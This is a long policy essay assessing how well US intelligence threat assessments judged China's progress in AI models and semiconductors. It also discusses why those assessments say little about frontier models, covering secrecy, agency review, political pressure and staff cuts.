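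Most of the argument is now about distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The technique is ordinary, and DeepSeek used it openly to make small models that imitate R1. American companies object when competitors distill their models, because their terms of service forbid it. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later said it had not done so deliberately, though the web pages it trained V3 on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

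Anthropic published more detail in February 2026, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of these and Moonshot for 3.4 million. Anthropic is well placed to count exchanges on its own service, but it can't see what the companies did with the answers or how much their models improved.

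Less than three weeks before the cut-off for the 2026 assessment, there was finally a public allegation, with numbers, that linked named Chinese laboratories to the taking of American AI. The AI section of that assessment doesn't mention theft.

Some of DeepSeek's progress can't have come from copying other models' answers. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek had to find its own way of teaching a model to reason, and it then published the method for others to check. V3's efficiency came from the design of the model and its training software, which a chatbot's replies don't reveal. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution also looked at about 200 people credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. More broadly, China leads the world in AI publications, according to Caixin Global's account of the Stanford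 index.

Distillation does offer a good explanation for why Chinese models follow closely but have never taken the lead. A model that learns from another's answers can catch up cheaply but gets little help in going further. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than in general tests. If the American models refused to write exploits, Kimi would have had few examples to learn from.

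A shortage of computing power could produce the same pattern, because training models on long tasks takes a lot of it. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after Kimi K3's launch because it couldn't meet demand.

The next year or so may help distinguish between the two explanations. American companies are now trying to block distillation, and Qi expects this to force Chinese developers to rely more on their own data, computing power and training methods. Distillation probably mattered a lot if the gap keeps widening while China's chip supply improves, and probably didn't if Chinese models keep pace. American companies are also using their own models to speed up research, so a wider gap over the past few months is weak evidence about the effect of distillation.

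### A correct judgment about image recognition

ODNI was correct that Chinese companies were "already world leaders" in voice and image recognition, but its claim still left readers poorly informed.

Chinese companies were clearly among the leaders in face and speech recognition. The US standards agency NIST has tested face recognition software from around the world for years, and Chinese developers such as SenseTime, CloudWalk and Yitu have repeatedly placed at or near the top, along with companies from Japan, France and the United States. In speech recognition, the Chinese company iFlytek has won a series of international contests.

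China had been strong in image and voice recognition for some time, and an analyst could have written ODNI's sentence in 2019. By January 2024, the more important question was how good China's language models were, which ODNI didn't address. When ODNI repeated the sentence a year later, readers could have taken it to mean that China's strength was still in image and voice recognition, although R1 had just come within months of the best American model.

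ODNI could have made a better judgment in January 2024 using only public information. It could have written that the best Chinese language models were probably about a year behind the best American ones, and that the gap would probably fall below six months within a year or so. To estimate the current gap, it needed to know only that nobody in China had matched GPT-4. The forecast that the gap would shrink would have been risky, but it would have turned out right.

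If the assessments are scored only on accuracy, the sentence about image recognition earns full credit and the omission of language models is not penalized. Any scoring of these assessments, including the one below, has this weakness.

### Scoring the judgments

| Judgment | Edition | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovations "will increasingly originate outside the United States" | 2019 | Too vague to test | Every record-setting model since 2023 is American, but China makes more notable models than before |
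| China is the main challenger to US technology leadership | 2021 | Borne out, for AI | No other country's models have come as close |
| New developments will come "with less warning" | 2021 | Too vague to test | R1 fits, but ODNI set no measure of warning |
| China's AI is "rapidly expanding and improving" | 2023 | Borne out | A Chinese model passed GPT-4 sixteen months later |
| It "could expand beyond domestic use" | 2023 | Too vague to test | True whatever happened |
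| Chinese companies are "already world leaders" in voice and image recognition | 2024, 2025 | Borne out | Results of public tests and contests |
| China uses theft to speed up its technology | 2024, 2025 | Still open, for AI | Attempts are well documented, but nobody has measured their effect |
| China has a boom in generative AI, with many models | 2025 | Borne out | Stanford counted 15 notable Chinese models for 2024 and 30 a year later |
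| China aims to displace the US as AI leader by 2030 | 2025, 2026 | Still open | Four years remain |
| The US leads in AI innovation and China is the "most capable competitor" | 2026 | Borne out | Epoch, CAISI and Artificial Analysis all agree |
| China is driving AI adoption at scale | 2026 | Borne out | Downloads of Chinese models rose steeply, though downloads aren't the same as use |

No judgment in the table is scored "not borne out", which is a good record for accuracy, but most of the successes were easy. All six judgments that were borne out would still have been right if the American lead had been twice as long. For example, ODNI called China the most capable competitor in March 2026, and the alternatives were far behind. In May 2025, the French company Mistral released a model that scored 134.9 on Epoch's index, while DeepSeek's newest model scored 141.8.

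The 2030 judgment can't be checked for some time, and the trend so far is a poor guide to it. China's lag fell from fourteen months in May 2024 to about four when R1 came out in January 2025. Extending that trend in a straight line would have put China in the lead by spring 2025, which did not happen.

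## How well did the forecasts about Chinese chips hold up?

ODNI gave Congress far more numbers about China's chip industry than about its AI. Most of those numbers concern factories for older chips, which nobody uses to train large models, and they seem to have been roughly right or a little low. ODNI gave no output figures for advanced chips. It said only, in 2024 and 2025, that China would have trouble making them well and in bulk. That judgment has held so far, but ODNI never applied it to AI processors and didn't address the subject in 2026.

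### Why chips limit AI

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, which developers divide among thousands of processors. The time it takes is roughly:

days = chip-hours ÷ (number of chips × 24)

Training V3 took DeepSeek 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. With chips half as fast, it would have needed twice as many chips or nearly four months. In practice, doubling the number of chips would not fully make up for their slower speed, because chips constantly exchange results during training and a larger group spends more time waiting. Companies also need chips to run finished models for customers.

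To make a chip, a factory projects a circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, while EUV machines use 13.5 nm light, which can draw much finer lines. A factory without EUV can still make small features by splitting one pattern into several exposures, but the exposures must line up almost perfectly, and every extra step adds cost and a chance of defects. ASML has sold China many DUV machines but has never delivered an EUV one.

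### The judgments

| Judgment | Edition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of world chip capacity rises from 11 percent in 2019 to 18 percent in 2025 | 2023 | Right direction, probably too low |
| China has 173 of the top 500 supercomputers, the US 128 | 2023 | Correct for June 2022; now 18 against 163 |
| China may have two unacknowledged exascale computers | 2023 | Still open, but plausible |
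| China makes 40 percent of 28 nm legacy chips by 2025 | 2024 | Probably close |
| China can make 7 nm chips but "will face challenges" with quality and volume without EUV | 2024, 2025 | Borne out, but hard to get wrong |
| China has 39.3 percent of world capacity for legacy logic chips | 2025 | Plausible, perhaps high |
| China adds more legacy capacity than the rest of the world combined through 2028 | 2025 | Still open |

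### Factories for older chips

In 2023 ODNI wrote that China led the world in building chip factories, with dozens planned by 2024, mostly for older technology. The industry association SEMI projected in mid-2024 that Chinese chipmakers would have almost a third of world capacity in 2025. The research firm Yole estimated that China had 21 percent of the capacity at foundries (factories that make chips for other companies) in 2024. Both figures are above ODNI's forecast of 18 percent, but the three may not count the same things. For example, ODNI didn't say whether it included foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's large memory plant in Xi'an.

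The 39.3 percent that ODNI reported in 2025 doesn't confirm the 2024 forecast of 40 percent, because the two figures measure different things. The forecast was about the output of 28 nm chips, while the later figure is the capacity to make all logic chips of 28 nm and older, and a new factory can run well below capacity. The 39.3 percent is also oddly precise for a figure given without a source. TrendForce, a market research company, had expected China to reach 39 percent of capacity for such chips only in 2027. Either China built faster than TrendForce expected or the two counted differently.

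ODNI explained the building boom by saying that Western export controls had made advanced chips difficult to produce, so China was "focusing on lower-capability, commodity chip technology". That was true of most of the new factories, but China was also making more advanced chips. In July 2022, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a bitcoin-mining computer and found a 7 nm chip from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. The 2023 edition doesn't mention this finding, although it came six months before the edition's cut-off.

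### Phones, bitcoin and the missing AI processor

In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm main chip that SMIC had made without EUV. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress the following month that she had no evidence China could make such chips at scale. Huawei later sold millions of the phones.

ODNI caught up in the 2024 edition, where it reported Chinese progress at 7 nm in chips for cryptocurrency mining and phones. TechInsights had already taken apart both products. By then SMIC was also making Huawei's Ascend 910B, a 7 nm AI processor, and Reuters had reported in November 2023 that the Chinese internet company Baidu had ordered 1,600 of them. ODNI left out AI processors in both 2024 and 2025, although they were the Chinese chips that mattered most for its judgments about AI.

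The omission matters because success with phone chips says little about AI processors, which are much larger. The share of chips on a wafer that work is called the yield. In the simplest model, where defects land at random,

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Huawei's phone chip covers about 1 square centimetre and the Ascend 910B's processor about 6.5. If D is 0.14, 87 percent of the phone chips work but only 40 percent of the AI processors. (Real factories can do somewhat better, because they can switch off the faulty part of a large chip and sell the rest.) Bitcoin chips are smaller still, so ODNI had picked the two easiest cases.

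A small edit in 2025 made the judgment about EUV easier to test but less well supported. In 2024 ODNI expected China to struggle to make "cutting-edge chips" without EUV machines, and in 2025 it changed the phrase to "these chips", meaning 7 nm ones. But TSMC of Taiwan had mass-produced 7 nm chips in 2018 with good yields, using only DUV machines. So the lack of EUV can't be the whole reason China struggles at 7 nm. SMIC also has less experience than TSMC, and export controls restrict its access to other tools and to maintenance. The 2024 wording was sound for chips much finer than 7 nm.

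ODNI also said in 2025 that Chinese researchers were exploring ways to make chips "as small as 3nm" on DUV machines. Such research was under way, so the statement was true, but it gave no estimate of when a product might appear. In December 2025 TechInsights found a newer SMIC process in another Huawei phone. It was finer than SMIC's 7 nm process but still well short of the 5 nm chips that TSMC and Samsung had been selling since 2020.

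### How many AI chips can China make?

The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on its latest AI processors was close to 40 percent, double the figure from a year earlier. That June, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

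Part of the disagreement is about whether to count Huawei chips that use processors made by TSMC. In 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC-made processor inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. CSIS later reported that TSMC had made more than two million such processors for companies acting as fronts for Huawei. Huawei could still use that stock in 2025, so a count of the AI chips it sold would have overstated what Chinese factories could produce. ODNI listed "sanctions evasion" among China's methods in 2025 but gave no example.

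Chinese chips also still perform worse than Nvidia's. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) reports estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60 to 70 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design, when running language models. At the low-precision arithmetic that newer systems tend to use, it is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. The article is a short news item that relies on other people's estimates, so these ratios may not be exact. Huawei makes up part of the difference by linking large numbers of its chips into clusters, which takes more chips and more electricity.

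At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei moved up the release of the training version of its next processor, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. It also admitted that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, as Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. This admission is good evidence for ODNI's judgment about volume, since a company has little reason to advertise a shortage of its own products, though Huawei may also have hoped to make its chips sound popular.

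Huawei is still doing well in China. Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, said that autumn that its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's there (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). ODNI could still be right, because a company can take most of a market with mediocre chips if both governments keep its main rival out. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) attributes Nvidia's retreat to geopolitics and China's push for self-reliance. But a reader of the 2025 edition, which mentioned phones and bitcoin miners, would hardly have expected Chinese AI processors to lead their home market within two years.

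### China's own lithography machines

ODNI's judgment depends on China remaining without EUV machines. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype. It produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

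*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that China's EUV effort had still produced no chips by August 2026. In October, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV, according to *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (WinFuture, 2026). Jo was unconvinced that China was close to catching up in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026). ASML delivered its first demonstration machines in 2006, and chips printed with EUV reached shops only in 2019. China may need less time because it knows the method works, but producing chips by 2028 looks optimistic.

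Progress with DUV is more immediate. China has started producing its own immersion DUV machines, which sharpen the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). James puts Chinese production at about five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. So SMIC still depends mainly on the foreign machines it already owns, as ODNI reported in 2025.

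### Export rules and retaliation

US policy changed repeatedly while these assessments were coming out. In October 2022 Washington barred sales to China of the best AI chips and many of the tools for making them. Nvidia designed the H800 to fall just within the limits, but Washington barred that too a year after the first rules. In April 2025 it stopped sales of a weaker chip, the H20, then allowed them again in the summer. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case.

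ODNI didn't forecast any of this, and it isn't supposed to predict US policy. But in 2024 it judged that limits on technology exports were hindering Beijing's economic and military goals, and Huawei's shortage of chips supports that judgment. In 2025 it added that China's broad technology push made it harder for Washington to protect critical technologies with narrow restrictions, and the H800 is a fair example of that difficulty.

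ODNI's warning about Chinese retaliation held up better than any of the chip forecasts. In March 2025, ODNI wrote that Beijing was willing to restrict mineral exports, and cited China's December 2024 ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a response to US chip controls. Ten days after ODNI presented that assessment, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements, this time in response to tariffs. Carmakers in several countries soon ran short of rare earth magnets.

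### Smuggling

Limits on domestic chip production constrain Chinese AI less if developers can get chips elsewhere. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the middle estimate is about right, the number of smuggled chips was not far below Kessler's ceiling for Huawei's 2025 output, and the smuggled chips were better.

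Nvidia long played down the smuggling of its chips into China. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of its AI chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was his first acknowledgement that advanced Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China.

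Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and had not knowingly diverted anything. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia was looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, but had found no proof that it smuggled chips. The Justice Department is also investigating, and Congress is considering further export controls. Huang's statement confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't give the amount, which is needed to estimate China's computing power.

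The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also raised reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Scott spoke of companies that "evade or outright violate" the controls. The distinction matters because a developer who rents time on a computer abroad never has to bring a chip into China. Scott was describing reports, not giving testimony, but ODNI's figures for Chinese factories would not include such computing power or the smuggled chips.

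### Supercomputers

ODNI's 2023 comparison of supercomputers was accurate but misleading, because it compared only the number of entries each country had on the TOP500 list. The list ranks the world's fastest computers twice a year, but includes only those whose owners submit results. In June 2022 China had a third more entries than the United States, yet the combined speed of the American machines was several times higher, partly because of one new machine, Frontier.

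The count has since fallen sharply. China had 40 systems on the list in November 2025, according to *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), which adds that the list greatly understates what China has. A year later China had 18 and the United States 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The count fell because China had largely stopped entering new supercomputers after Washington sanctioned several of its computing centres, and faster machines pushed the old ones off the list, not because China scrapped them.

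ODNI also said that China "may now have" two exascale computers, each able to do a quintillion calculations a second, that it had neither acknowledged nor submitted for independent testing. There was decent evidence for this, since a Chinese team had won a major supercomputing prize in 2021 for work on a new machine that wasn't on the list. ODNI added that China planned more by 2025.

In June 2026, China's LineShine supercomputer entered the TOP500 list in first place at 2.198 exaflops (quintillions of calculations a second), using a custom Chinese processor (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). LineShine makes the two earlier machines more plausible but doesn't confirm them. The processor's Chinese design also doesn't show which factory made the chips or with what equipment.

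LineShine is less impressive for AI. It has no dedicated AI processors, and it came fourth on a test that includes the less precise arithmetic common in AI, running at less than half the speed of the American machine El Capitan. Experts told Reuters, in *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), that the result might reflect Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its place in the AI race. Companies also train most large models in private data centres that never appear on the list, so neither the 2022 count nor the 2026 ranking is a good guide to who has more computing power for AI.

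### What the 2026 edition left out

In its 2026 assessment, ODNI linked advanced chips to AI and noted that few regions can make them, but it didn't say how well China can. The assessment contains no chip generations in nanometres and no figure for Chinese output, and it doesn't mention EUV or chip smuggling.

Besides the line about China depending less on the United States, ODNI mentioned chips in two other places. In the pages on Africa, it noted that China wants self-reliance in computer processing. It also wrote that a conflict between China and Taiwan "may disrupt" US access to chip technology, where the 2025 edition used "would disrupt". The softer verb probably doesn't reflect a new judgment, because the same paragraph describes "tech supply chains disrupted" even if the United States stays out of the conflict.

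The edition came out three months after the report of an EUV prototype and two months after Washington opened the way for H200 sales. Whether those sales were wise depended partly on how many comparable chips China could make itself, but ODNI gave Congress no estimate. Kessler had given one in open session nine months earlier.

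## Why do the public assessments say so little about leading AI models?

The Commerce Department has told Congress how many AI chips Huawei could make, and CAISI, part of the same department, has estimated how many months Chinese models trail American ones. ODNI has published neither kind of figure and has never named a Chinese model, not even DeepSeek's R1. It hasn't said why, but former officials, critics and the documents themselves suggest several reasons, which explain different omissions.

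### Secrecy

In April 2021 Emily Harding, who had written and reviewed these assessments in government, explained in CSIS's *The Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment* that the intelligence community publishes its conclusions but will never "show its work", because the underlying data would expose sources. Writing in Project Syndicate, Kent Harrington, a former senior CIA analyst, similarly described the 2023 edition as top-line conclusions worded to protect "sources and methods".

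Protecting sources is a good reason to withhold some facts about AI. If US agencies had test results for an unreleased Chinese model, or knew how many smuggled chips a laboratory owned, publishing that information would help China work out how they got it. Even an estimate based on public tests could suggest that the agencies had secret information if it differed a lot from everyone else's.

Protecting sources is a poor reason to leave out R1, which anyone could download. ODNI also publishes figures on subjects that are much harder to observe, such as its 2026 estimate that al-Qa'ida probably has between 15,000 and 28,000 members. A range that wide protects the source and still informs readers, and an estimate such as "four to ten months behind" would have done the same for AI.

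The main public argument about vagueness in the 2026 edition was over hacking. In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (National Interest, 2026), Mark Montgomery and Jo Yang of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, accused ODNI of hedging on the most pressing threats. They approved, however, of the way ODNI treated AI and quantum computing as aids to hostile operations and tied them to the defence of critical infrastructure. That praise is generous, since the technology chapter never mentions critical infrastructure by name.

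Emilio Iasiello, a former cyber intelligence analyst, defended ODNI in *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment*, published by OODA Loop. He argued that the assessment is meant to show what most worries the agencies, and that reliability matters more than detail in a consensus document. Montgomery and Yang had complained that ODNI didn't name Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking groups. Iasiello answered that companies at risk from these groups already get classified briefings, and that everyone else can read indictments, government advisories and reports from security firms.

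The same defence would work for AI models, since CAISI and private testers publish plenty about them. But ODNI had named both hacking groups in its 2025 edition, so no rule required it to leave them out a year later. Readers also can't learn from a private report whether the government agrees with it. For example, members of Congress could read Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories had copied its models on a large scale, but only the agencies could tell them whether other intelligence supported it.

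### The one-year horizon

ODNI concentrates on threats "primarily during the next year". This could explain why it doesn't discuss what Chinese AI might do in the 2030s, but not why it says nothing about models that people were already using. ODNI also sometimes looks further ahead. The 2026 edition covers an icebreaker that Russia may finish by 2030 and missiles that Iran could build by 2035.

Until 2025 the NIC had a separate unit for long-term analysis, the Strategic Futures Group, which published a report called *Global Trends* every four years. In *DNI's Final ATA Oral Remarks to SSCI*, Avril Haines (2021) told senators that the agencies would also "more effectively integrate longer-term destabilizing trends" into their everyday work.

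Tulsi Gabbard abolished the group in August 2025. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation, her team found that a draft of the next *Global Trends* broke professional standards to promote political views that conflicted with all of Trump's national security priorities. That is an odd complaint, because a forecast can conflict with a president's priorities and still be right. ODNI hasn't published the draft, so outsiders can't judge whether it was partisan. Either way, closing the group removed the obvious public place for a judgment about Chinese AI in 2030 or 2035.

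### Eighteen agencies and one text

Harding wrote that an assessment of about 25 pages takes months to produce, including weeks of review by 18 agencies, and that recent events get left out as a result. One of her examples was a blackout at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, which the 2021 edition leaves out. But the blackout happened on 11 April 2021, two days after the information cut-off, so it would have been left out even if the review had been very quick.

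The 2021 edition did rather well on Iran. ODNI wrote that without sanctions relief, Iranian officials would probably consider enriching uranium up to 60 percent, and within days of the cut-off Iran announced that it would. The same procedure should have allowed an equally specific judgment about AI.

The agencies can also add news late. The 2026 edition includes a cyberattack that a group linked to Iran claimed on 11 March, three days before the cut-off, along with the group's claim to have erased 200,000 systems. So slow drafting can't explain why the 2025 edition left out R1.

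The need for agreement probably reduces the assessments' precision more than it delays them. Every agency can agree to call China "the most capable competitor", but an estimate that China was seven months behind would start an argument about which benchmarks to use, and the easiest way to end the argument is to delete the number. ODNI can publish a disagreement, as it did over the origins of COVID-19, but in that case Congress and the public were demanding an answer.

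### Leaving America out of the comparison

US intelligence agencies study foreign countries and have no particular mandate to evaluate American companies. But an analyst has to evaluate OpenAI to say how far DeepSeek trails it. Comparing a rival with one's own side is known as net assessment, and other organizations have traditionally done it. CAISI was set up to test AI models and can test American and Chinese models on the same tasks.

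This is the best explanation for the missing number. It fits the 2021 foreword's warning that the assessment left out adversaries' vulnerabilities, since a lag in AI is a vulnerability. ODNI dropped that warning in 2023 but seems to have kept leaving vulnerabilities out. Harrington's main criticism of that year's edition was that it covered China's military, economic and technological advances but too little of its domestic political troubles.

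Still, ODNI has sometimes compared other countries with the United States. It compared Chinese and American supercomputers in 2023 and stated in 2026 that the United States leads in AI innovation. It also could have named a Chinese model and described what it could do without comparing it to an American one.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also told the intelligence agencies to gather and share intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects" that might affect national security. It called for the agencies and the Pentagon to regularly conduct joint assessments of how far American and rival security services had adopted AI. Analysts already had these instructions when they wrote the 2026 edition, but its public text shows no sign that they studied leading foreign models.

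### Did the agencies have the expertise?

The most thorough outside review of US intelligence on China is *The China Deep Dive*, published by the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence in September 2020. Committee staff from both parties spent hundreds of hours interviewing intelligence officers, examined thousands of assessments and visited more than a dozen parts of the intelligence community. Their central finding was that the community had "not sufficiently adapted" to a world shaped by China's rise and new technology. They blamed much of this on two decades of putting counterterrorism first.

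Several of the committee's recommendations apply directly to AI. It wanted the agencies to hire more technologists and let them specialise narrowly without hurting their chances of promotion. It called for an outside review of how the agencies manage open-source intelligence, meaning information that anyone can obtain. It also advised the NIC to put the questions that matter most to policymakers ahead of those the agencies can answer with high confidence.

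That last piece of advice describes the imbalance in later assessments quite well. Agencies with satellites and decades of practice can count missiles and launch sites confidently, so the public text is full of them. Judging how good a language model is, and what it will let an army or a hacker do, is a newer task, and much of the evidence is in technical papers and code. Harding similarly wrote in 2021 that the warning signs of many new threats are not "stealable secrets".

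The agencies made changes in response, so the 2020 review can't show that analysts still lacked expertise in 2025. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that he had shifted resources within the intelligence budget towards China. In October 2021 the CIA created one mission centre for China and another that covers technology. But Ratcliffe's complaint in 2025 about how the CIA handled public information suggests that part of the problem remained.

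The AI passages read as if generalists had written them for other generalists. They define AI, list its uses and explain why chips matter. But an expert might have written the same passages for readers in Congress, so they are only weak evidence of how much the analysts knew about AI.

### Political pressure

Gabbard acknowledged in her prepared ODNI testimony that the 2026 assessment followed the priorities of the National Security Strategy. The assessment sounds more political than its predecessors. Its foreword praises a policy rather than assessing a threat when it credits "President Trump sealing the U.S.–Mexico border" with success against migration.

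The National Security Strategy of late 2025 listed AI, biotechnology and quantum computing as fields in which the United States wants its technology and standards to lead the world. That helps explain why AI and quantum computing got their own chapter near the front. But it can't explain the silence about models, because an author trying to please the White House could easily have filled that chapter with evidence of the American lead.

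Pressure on the NIC is well documented in another case. In spring 2025 the council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua, which undercut President Trump's legal case for deporting its alleged members. The New York Times published emails in which Gabbard's acting chief of staff, Joe Kent, asked for a rewrite so that the document would not be "used against the DNI or POTUS". Gabbard then removed the council's two most senior officials. ODNI officials said at the time that she was ending politicisation, and ODNI's fact sheet attributes the removals to leaks of classified information.

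The council's work on China has also drawn criticism from the other direction. In March, The Washington Times (2026) reported that China experts thought the assessment showed too little concern about a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The newspaper named the NIC officer who, according to former officials, had drafted the passage, and described him as a holdover from the Biden administration. Seeing a colleague treated this way gives other analysts a reason to write briefly and cautiously about China.

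None of these cases involved AI, and the timing is evidence against politics as the main cause. ODNI wrote nothing about the quality of Chinese language models in 2023 or 2024, when Joe Biden was president and the China chapters were harsh. Even so, political pressure may well have softened the tone in 2026 and removed some of the sharper lines about China.

### What Congress has asked for

The law that mandates the assessment requires it to cover worldwide threats but doesn't list specific subjects, so ODNI could leave out AI and still comply.

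Congress has asked for AI reports outside the ATA. In December 2019, the intelligence authorisation act for fiscal years 2018 to 2020 required a report on how foreign governments could use deepfakes, including the capabilities of China and Russia, and notification of any foreign deepfakes aimed at US elections. A year later, the act that made the ATA compulsory also required the director to produce a one-off assessment of technology trends in AI, microchips and semiconductors. That was two years before ChatGPT, and no widely known public version of the assessment exists.

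Since then, Congress has used these acts mostly to direct how US agencies should buy, use and protect AI. In the act for fiscal year 2026, for example, it told the National Security Agency to prepare a guide to protecting advanced American AI from theft by foreign states. In the larger defence law that contains this act, Congress also named DeepSeek and ordered the Pentagon to keep the company's products off its systems. ODNI's assessment, published three months later, did not name DeepSeek.

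In June 2023, Senators Michael Bennet, Todd Young and Mark Warner introduced the bill that came closest to requiring the missing comparison. It would have created an Office of Global Competition Analysis to combine intelligence with commercial data and compare the United States with other countries in technologies such as AI. The bill didn't become law. All three sponsors sit on the Senate Intelligence Committee, but only Young asked about Chinese AI at its March 2025 hearing.

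### A smaller ODNI

ODNI had nearly 2,000 employees when Gabbard took over in February 2025 and about 1,500 by that August, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). She planned to cut that to 1,300. Many Republicans in Congress also wanted a smaller office, and Tom Cotton introduced a bill in June 2025 to cap its staff at 650.

The August reorganisation gave the NIC additional work from the centres for foreign influence, cyber threats, and weapons proliferation and biosecurity, and moved the council from Reston, Virginia, to ODNI's headquarters. ODNI argued that the council already covered these subjects and that the separate centres were redundant. It also told IARPA, the agencies' research funding body, to work on near-term problems instead of long-term ideas that might never prove relevant. However, 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National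 Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* reports that Gabbard wanted to invest in AI and build it into analysts' work. That might help analysts get through Chinese technical papers faster, but the agencies would still need people who understand them.

Much deeper cuts to the council came in the summer of 2026. Gabbard left in June, and Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no background in national security, acting director. ODNI lost about 200 people to firings and reassignments between 1 June and late July (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*, 2026). About 20 of them left the NIC, including senior officers who oversaw analysis on China, Russia and Europe, and the official in charge of the council went on administrative leave. On 28 July Pulte announced a fifth round of terminations and a 30 percent staff reduction, but didn't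 disclose how many people it affected (DiMolfetta, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, 2026). The New York Times doubted how far these cuts had gone, according to the newsletter article *Estimating the estimators*.

Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor and financial regulator, took office as director on 3 August (ODNI, *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence*, 2026). Palmer (2026) reported in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* that he wants to return ODNI to its "traditional" functions, such as coordinating the 18 agencies. By November he was asking some former staff to come back, starting with officers ODNI had sent back to their home agencies, according to Lynch (2026) in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings*.

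The 2026 cuts can't explain the thin coverage of AI, because they came after that year's edition. The 2025 changes could have affected that edition, but the three before it came from a larger ODNI and were no more informative about leading models. The next assessment, due on 1 February 2027, will be a better test of whether the cuts affect coverage. The council has to write it after losing senior China specialists, in a year when Chinese models have improved a great deal and American ones even more.

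### What can a reader infer from silence?

Silence is informative only if ODNI would probably have spoken up had it known something. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the agencies have a good classified estimate of the gap between Chinese and American AI. Suppose also that ODNI would leave such an estimate out of the public text 90 percent of the time, and that it obviously can't publish one it doesn't have. After reading a text without an estimate, the reader should think the chance that one exists is

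(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.78

The silence lowers the probability that the agencies have an estimate only slightly, from 80 percent to 78. ODNI usually does publish its estimates on missiles. If it left one out only 10 percent of the time, the same calculation would give 29 percent, and readers would have reason to worry. ODNI has never published an estimate of the AI gap, so readers can infer very little about what the agencies know from its absence in any one edition.

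There are also reasons to think that the classified account is fuller. The White House asked the agencies for intelligence on foreign frontier AI, the NIC offers policymakers more information in a classified setting, and Ratcliffe told the Senate in 2025 that he could discuss technological competition with China more fully in a closed session. The House committee's 2020 review contained 36 public recommendations and more than 100 classified ones, so the public saw about a quarter of the total.

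A public assessment can be more confident than the classified version, as well as shorter. In October 2002 the CIA published a paper on Iraq's weapons that was based on a classified estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the public version had dropped many of the caveats and presented the judgments as more certain than they were. ODNI's unqualified statement that China aims to lead in AI by 2030 could likewise be more cautious in the classified version.

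But a fuller classified account isn't necessarily a good one. The House staff had access to secret assessments and concluded that the agencies were not keeping up with China and new technology. Outsiders can't review the classified work on AI this way, but the intelligence committees are allowed to read both versions and could publish a judgment of the secret one without revealing its contents.
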